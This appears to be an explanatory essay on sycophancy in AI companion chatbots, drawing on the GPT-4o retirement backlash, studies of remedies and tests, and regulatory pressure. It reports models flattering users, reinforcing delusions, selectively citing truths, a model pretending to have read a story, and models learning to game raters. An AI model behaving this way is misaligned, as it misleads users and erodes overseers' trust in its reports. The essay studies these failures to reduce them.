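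*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected Japanese and English comments from just after the switch. One Japanese user said the old model had felt warmer, like a friend, and that they had cried all morning. An English speaker missed its "warmth and understanding" and compared the change to losing a companion. Others complained that the new model reasoned badly or contradicted itself. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, paraphrases a user who had relied on GPT-4o to critique fiction and said GPT-5 had pretended to read a story.

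In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% expressed practical reliance on it, with both figures including the 6% that expressed both. In many posts, users also objected to losing the choice of model. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers many more posts, about 57,400 that could be assigned a theme. About 15% were about people's experiences with GPT-4o, and another 15% were about OpenAI's response and whether to trust the company. A further 11% were about organising the campaign, and 10% were about users' rights and AI governance. So a good deal of the anger was about how OpenAI had treated its customers.

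### Did people miss being agreed with?

None of the complaints quoted above is about being contradicted, but people who miss flattery may not describe it that way. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants felt more understood by the affirming chatbot. Someone who says GPT-4o understood them may therefore partly mean it agreed with them.

Critics of GPT-5 called it "cold" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, disputes that the newer ones had lost their empathy. It suggests interpreting the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of the new model's abilities. This seems too simple, since people can grieve for a model and also be right that its replacement is worse for their work. Some posts in Lai's study expressed both attachment and practical reliance.

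There is better evidence that a change of personality can hurt even when the companion doesn't become less agreeable. Zhang and Xie interviewed a woman who had created a shy male friend on the Chinese app Xingye. After changes to the platform, he gradually became flirtatious and, if anything, more eager to please. She felt as if she had suddenly lost a close friend, and she stopped using the app. A participant in the study by Pang and colleagues said that after an update it was as though a customer service representative were wearing her lover's face.

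Losing the model's warmth and identity therefore probably explains much of the grief over GPT-4o, and many people would have protested even if GPT-5 had flattered them just as much. Nobody can say how much the loss of agreement added, because OpenAI changed at the same time the model's tone, abilities and willingness to agree. It also initially gave people no choice about the switch, which was a separate reason for complaint.

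This means a companion that becomes more candid overnight could upset the woman with the sister in two ways. She may dislike hearing that her plan is a mistake, and she may feel that the companion she knew is gone. An experiment that gives people a new chatbot can measure only the first reaction.

### How often does correction end a bond?

Interviews and forum posts can't answer this question. The four groups of interviewees total 85 people, most of them young and many recruited from online communities where people discuss their AI relationships. Someone who deleted a companion after one unwelcome remark and thought no more about it is unlikely to volunteer for an hour-long interview. Forum posts, in contrast, overrepresent people who are upset, because they have more reason to write. Neither source shows how many corrections people accepted without complaint.

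Usage data could help, but the figure OpenAI has published is hard to interpret. *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT-4o on February 13* (Nairametrics, 2026) quotes the company as saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that the vast majority of usage had moved to GPT-5.2. This might suggest that almost everyone had accepted a less flattering chatbot.

However, The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back only for paying subscribers. If, say, one user in twenty paid, the 0.1% of all users who chose GPT-4o would be 2% of those who could. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The figure also leaves out anyone who had already quit ChatGPT, and it doesn't show whether the newer models ever corrected the users who switched to them.

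A company could get a better answer from its own records. It could take users who had confided in a chatbot for months and had just described a doubtful plan, and compare those the chatbot corrected with those who got a neutral reply. Ideally, it would assign the replies at random, since a chatbot may be more likely to correct people whose plans are worse. A month later, the company would need to check how many in each group still used the chatbot and how many still consulted it about decisions. Measuring only continued use would miss people who kept chatting but stopped asking for advice.

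## How can a companion be trained and tested to correct people without driving them away?

Developers can make a chatbot less sycophantic by instructing it, rewording what users tell it, or training it further. All three help, but most researchers who tested them had AI models grade the replies and didn't ask users how the replies felt. A chatbot can also pass many sycophancy tests by disagreeing with everyone, a flaw that matters a great deal for a companion.

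### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company intends its models to behave, treats tone and truthfulness differently. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model can adjust its tone to suit the conversation without being told to. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that it should drop only on explicit instruction, so that they don't "quietly drift based on vibes". If the woman who plans to cut off her sister sounds hurt, a model that follows the Spec should speak more gently but keep the same opinion of her plan. In August 2026, OpenAI also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as her assumption about why her sister forgot.

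Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets a similar standard. It asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest" without becoming "dishonestly diplomatic", and it treats deliberately vague answers meant to placate someone as dishonest. It lists honesty under ethics, ahead of helpfulness. The warm correction about the sister would meet this standard, but the neutral reply would not if Claude listed the options to avoid saying it thought the plan was a mistake.

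These policies give less protection to people who use a companion app from another company. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but developers who build on its models write their own instructions and can override the defaults. A company could tell a candid model to play a boyfriend who always agrees. The line "Forget the professional advice for a moment," from a "chatbot therapist," appears on the cover of *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report on companion chatbots as mental health support.

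A written policy is also partly a target. OpenAI says it usually writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do. To measure the gap, Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 parts of the document. GPT-4o complied in 72% of the conversations and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. These overall rates are weak evidence about sycophancy because the test averaged fewer than three conversations per part. Another OpenAI model graded the responses, without input from users.

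### Instructions, and questions in place of statements

The simplest remedy is an instruction in the system prompt. It also has the clearest evidence about how users respond. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first persona flattered users less, but users also trusted it less.

Some instructions would suit a companion better than others. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) tested models over several rounds of objections. One instruction was not to agree with statements "solely because" the user had made them, which would work for the woman's companion. Another was to be skeptical of whatever came directly from the user and to rely on the model's own knowledge. That makes sense for a question about history, but the companion knows nothing about the sister except what the woman has told it.

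*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) compared two remedies for sycophancy, giving the model a plain instruction and turning the user's statement into a question. The study used 40 yes-or-no questions that have no clear answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. A model rewrote each question in versions that included a plain statement, a belief and a conviction. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to every version, and two models graded the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

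Questions drew almost no sycophancy. When users phrased the same claim as a statement, belief or conviction, sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points out of 15. Scores also rose as users sounded more certain.

Dubois and colleagues then tried several ways of handling claims that weren't questions. In the table, a lower coefficient means less sycophancy. The last column converts the coefficients into the odds, relative to no remedy, that a reply scores above any given point on the scale.

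| Remedy | Coefficient | Relative odds of a more sycophantic reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| The model rewords the claim as a question, then answers | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| A separate model rewords the claim, and the answering model sees only the question | −0.55 | 0.19 |

Rewording by a separate model cut the odds by about four fifths, the instruction cut them by a little under half, and changing "I believe" to "the user believes" cut them by about a fifth.

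The most effective version can hide a user's hurt from the answering model, which is an obvious drawback for a companion. If the woman writes that she is cutting off her sister for forgetting her birthday, the model might receive only "Is it wise to cut off a sister who forgot a birthday?" That wording puts less pressure on the model to agree, but it leaves out her feelings. The graders looked for excessive agreement, flattery and three similar faults, but did not score warmth.

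To get round this, the companion could use the question to reach a verdict and then write the reply with the woman's own words in view. Isley and colleagues separated judgement from wording in a similar way without changing the verdicts, though neither study tested the combination. The question would also have to be fair. If it left out ten years of neglect, the answer would be wrong. Some questions are also plainly requests for agreement, like the title of *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models.

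A second model could also judge whether the user needs correcting. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), an assessor reads the whole conversation, decides whether the user seems to hold a delusional belief, rates its confidence and recommends how the chatbot should respond. The study measured empathy as well as safety. For everyday corrections, the assessor would need to assess something broader, such as whether a plan rests on an assumption the user hasn't checked.

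### Training a model to hold its ground

Researchers have been training models against sycophancy for several years. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) used artificial examples to teach models that a user's opinion doesn't affect whether a claim is true. This worked best when the researchers removed claims that the model couldn't judge. Training on those claims could teach a model to disagree at random, because it has no good basis for disagreeing.

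*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) proposed adjusting only the small set of internal components most responsible for sycophancy. Llama-2-13B, for example, abandoned 1,941 of 2,393 correct answers when a user said "I don't think that's true".

AI models can now do much of this research themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to fix ten faults in small open models, including sycophancy. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and one agent recorded a recipe of this kind:

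1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model and give it a question with no hint of what the user thinks.
2. Give the model in training the same question, with pressure from the user added.
3. Adjust that model until its answer under pressure matches the one the frozen copy gives without it.

The training method depends on the model already giving good answers when nobody is pressuring it. If it doesn't, the training can make its answers worse. Chen and colleagues cite Africa and Mani, who found that training a model to be consistent can entrench its existing bad tendencies.

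In two runs with the full system, the best methods closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model's sycophancy scores and perfect ones. The training left most of the sycophancy in place, at least in a model this small. The improvement carried over to a test the agents hadn't seen, from *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), in which users build false assumptions into their questions and keep pushing back.

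In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples targeting all ten faults at once for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training, so cost is a weak reason to leave a model sycophantic.

It is less clear whether people would still enjoy talking to these models. To check for side effects, Chen and colleagues tested the small models' knowledge, mathematics and ability to follow instructions. They acknowledge that the methods may harm abilities they didn't measure, and warmth could be one of them. Even on the abilities they did measure, a model could have dropped about ten points and still passed the check.

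Another of the agents' methods could make a companion stubborn. The model answers a question, receives a stock objection beginning "Are you sure?", and writes two replies, one that stands firm and one that gives in. Training then favours the firm reply. The paper describes no step that checks whether the first answer was right, so the model may learn to defend its mistakes. If the woman objects that her sister has ignored her for ten years, her companion should revise its answer.

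Using a steering vector to make a companion less sycophantic might accidentally make it colder. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, the vector that made a chatbot seek a relationship also made it more sycophantic. Kirk and colleagues collected users' ratings, so they could see how people judged the steered chatbot.

### Tests that a contrarian can pass

*Yes Boss the AI that always agrees with you is not helping*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an attempt to penalise a model for agreeing with users who were wrong. The model started disagreeing with everything. A test with only mistaken users would have given the model a high score.

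Suppose three chatbots each hear 100 unwise plans and 100 sound ones.

| Chatbot | Unwise plans it objects to | Sound plans it objects to | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatterer | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Contrarian | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Careful advisor | 75 | 15 | 60 |

The contrarian ranks first when only the unwise plans are counted, but the difference between the columns shows that it is no better than the flatterer at telling good plans from bad ones.

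The rate of false objections matters even more in ordinary use, because most plans are probably sound. If a quarter of the plans people bring are unwise, the careful advisor would object to 30 of every 100, and about 11 of those objections, more than a third, would be mistaken. The contrarian would object to 90, three quarters of them mistakenly. A company that wants people to take corrections seriously should therefore work as hard to reduce unnecessary objections as missed ones.

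The best way to catch a contrarian chatbot is to write test cases in pairs that differ in one important fact. In one version, the sister has missed a single birthday. In the other, she has ignored the woman for ten years, and the missed birthday is only the latest example. The chatbot passes if it opposes the plan in the first version and supports it in the second. Family quarrels have no answer key, but researchers could show both versions to a varied panel and keep only the pairs on which nearly everyone agrees.

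Pairs can also show why a model changed its answer. A model may give way to please the user or, as *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggests, because it learned something from what the user said. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) has several test items that help separate these explanations. After the model answers, the user either asks for its final answer or says, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" If the model changes its answer only after the objection, being asked again can't be the reason.

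Other items give the model a bad reason to agree. In one, a user admits to getting such questions wrong almost every time, then suggests an answer. In another, a professor says it would make their day if a particular answer were right. A companion might face the same pressure if the woman told it how relieved she would be if it agreed with her.

Naveed and Fain's two-party test needs no answer key, but a contrarian model can pass it too. They counted only how often a model cleared both people in a dispute, so a model that blames everybody would get a perfect score of zero. Also counting how often a model blames both people would fix this, as long as the test includes disputes in which only one person was to blame.

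Fact-checking the replies isn't enough either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a perfectly rational user who discusses something uncertain with a chatbot. In each round the user states an opinion, and the chatbot either answers impartially or picks the reply that best supports that opinion. According to The Decoder, the researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each rate of flattery. Users were less likely to become confident of something false when the chatbot could make only true statements, but the danger remained because it could still choose which truths to mention. The woman's companion could remind her of every slight she has described without mentioning any of the kindnesses.

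### Short tests and long relationships

A companion that behaves well in a short test may still behave badly after an hour. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) audited ChatGPT in the chat product and through the API that developers use. Two versions encouraged delusions to a similar degree for the first few turns, then diverged sharply in the second half of the conversation. In the chat product, GPT-5 was about half as sycophantic as GPT-4o and escalated delusions about a sixth as much.

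Replaying old conversations can also make a model look safer than it is. Stanford researchers gave GPT-4o the messages that users had sent in harmful conversations, most of them originally with GPT-4o. It produced far fewer delusion-linked replies than the original conversations contained. Some of this drop was to be expected, because the researchers had chosen conversations that went badly. But the replays also lacked the original system prompts and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, so the researchers warn that their test may underestimate the problem in real products. Newer and larger models were not consistently better.

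In long conversations, a chatbot should also let users correct themselves. In one *DelusionEval* (2026) example, a user told Grok 4 that a memory involving a car hadn't happened. Grok praised the user for noticing, then said the memory was a "vestibule vision" from outside this timeline. A crude test might count that reply as agreement with a user who was right, although it talked the user out of a sensible doubt. If the woman says she may have been unfair to her sister, a good companion should let her think so.

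### Who decides how candid a companion is?

After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. A setting for how candid the AI is would suit people like the woman in China who complained that her AI never challenged her. But the people who most need correction may turn the candour off. When Ibrahim and colleagues let participants choose, most preferred the affirming chatbot.

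It would be safer for the setting to control how and how often a companion disagrees, but not its opinion. On "gentle", it might raise only serious objections and respond to the user's feelings first. On "frank", it might mention small ones too. On either setting, it would tell the woman that cutting off her sister looks like a mistake. This follows the Model Spec, which lets tone adapt freely but not truthfulness.

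Some adults will still want a companion that always takes their side, and forbidding that would be heavy-handed. If they have to ask for it explicitly, they at least know why it agrees with them. They could easily forget after a few months, so the app should remind them of their choice whenever they ask about a serious decision.

Users could also say in advance when they want correction. On a calm day the woman might tell her companion, "If I'm about to cut someone off while I'm angry, tell me to wait." When she announces her plan, it can remind her of that request. She may resent the advice less if it was her own idea, and she has less reason to blame an update for the sudden disagreement.

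None of the experiments described so far tested such an agreement, so its benefits are a guess. It would achieve little if she could cancel it immediately while angry, but never letting her cancel it would be overbearing. A reasonable compromise is for any change to take effect the next day. She would still be free to ignore the advice or close the app.

### Asking again a month later

People who rate a reply immediately favour the one that feels best that evening. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it would revise how it collects feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". For a companion, this could mean asking the woman a month later what she did, how it turned out and whether she would want the same advice again.

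The people who answer a survey about regret may not be typical. Suppose 100 people follow flattering advice and 40 come to regret it. Many of those 40 have left the app, so only 10 of them answer, compared with 45 of the 60 who are content. The company sees 10 regrets in 55 answers, or 18%, when the true figure is 40%. To reduce this bias, it would need to choose people at random and work hard to reach them, including those who have left.

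Regret is also an imperfect guide to whether advice was good. If the woman cuts off her sister, she may persuade herself that it was for the best. If she calls her sister instead, she will never see the estrangement she avoided, and may remember only that her companion was annoying about it. Companies should also ask outside reviewers to judge the advice based on the information the chatbot had at the time.

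Waiting a month for each rating would slow training down. Chen and colleagues expect a similar problem with faults that appear only over days of work, and suggest looking for easily collected early measures that predict the later result. A company could survey a few thousand users after a month and train a model to predict their answers from the original conversations. It would have to keep checking the predictions against new surveys, because a chatbot could learn to raise its predicted ratings without improving the real ones, just as earlier models learned to please raters.

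### Would a candid companion lose its users?

The commercial objection is that people will leave an honest companion for one that flatters them, so the honest company will earn less and its former users will get no correction at all. OpenAI faced this kind of pressure with GPT-4o, which it brought back after customers protested. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when OpenAI retired it.

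The experiments suggest that the loss would be modest. In the three-week trial, people dropped out at similar rates whether their chatbot affirmed or challenged them, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that users preferred the usual amount of flattery to extra flattery. But even a small rise in monthly departures adds up. If 5% of users leave each month, 54% remain after a year. If correction raises that to 6%, 48% remain, which leaves the company with about 12% fewer of its original users. The trial could easily have missed an effect of that size.

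Flattery also has costs that don't appear in retention figures until later, so a company that counts only subscriptions will overestimate its value. Silberling notes that GPT-4o was at the centre of several lawsuits over self-harm and delusional behaviour.

A company also can't easily claim that the problem is unsolvable. In a study covered in PC Gamer's *Grok 4.1 instructed the user to drive an iron nail*, some models reinforced a user's delusions while others, under identical conditions, kept an independent view and intervened. Nicholls, the lead researcher, argues that since some models already meet this standard, the rest of the industry should be able to as well. This is persuasive for delusions, but ordinary quarrels are harder because it is less obvious when a user is wrong.

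OpenAI has promised to optimise its models' replies for users' benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", but the company decides which time is beneficial. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* suggests asking companies which executive is accountable for sycophancy and how much that person's pay depends on user growth or revenue per user, which is easier to check. If a manager's bonus rises with daily use, a written policy against flattery may have little effect.

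### Official demands

Official pressure could weaken the commercial objection, because a company loses less by being candid if its rivals have to be candid too. By November 2025, 44 US state attorneys general had signed a letter pressing company leaders about chatbots' harm to children and teenagers, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had written to OpenAI's board, according to Georgetown Law (2025). In December, dozens of attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, with concerns about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", as quoted in Briefly's *Chatbots Romeos increase engagement, harm mental health*. These letters don't have the force of law, but attorneys general can follow them with lawsuits. If they or legislators set a standard for flattery, they should ask for results from paired tests, since a companion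 that objects to everything could meet a simple limit on agreement.
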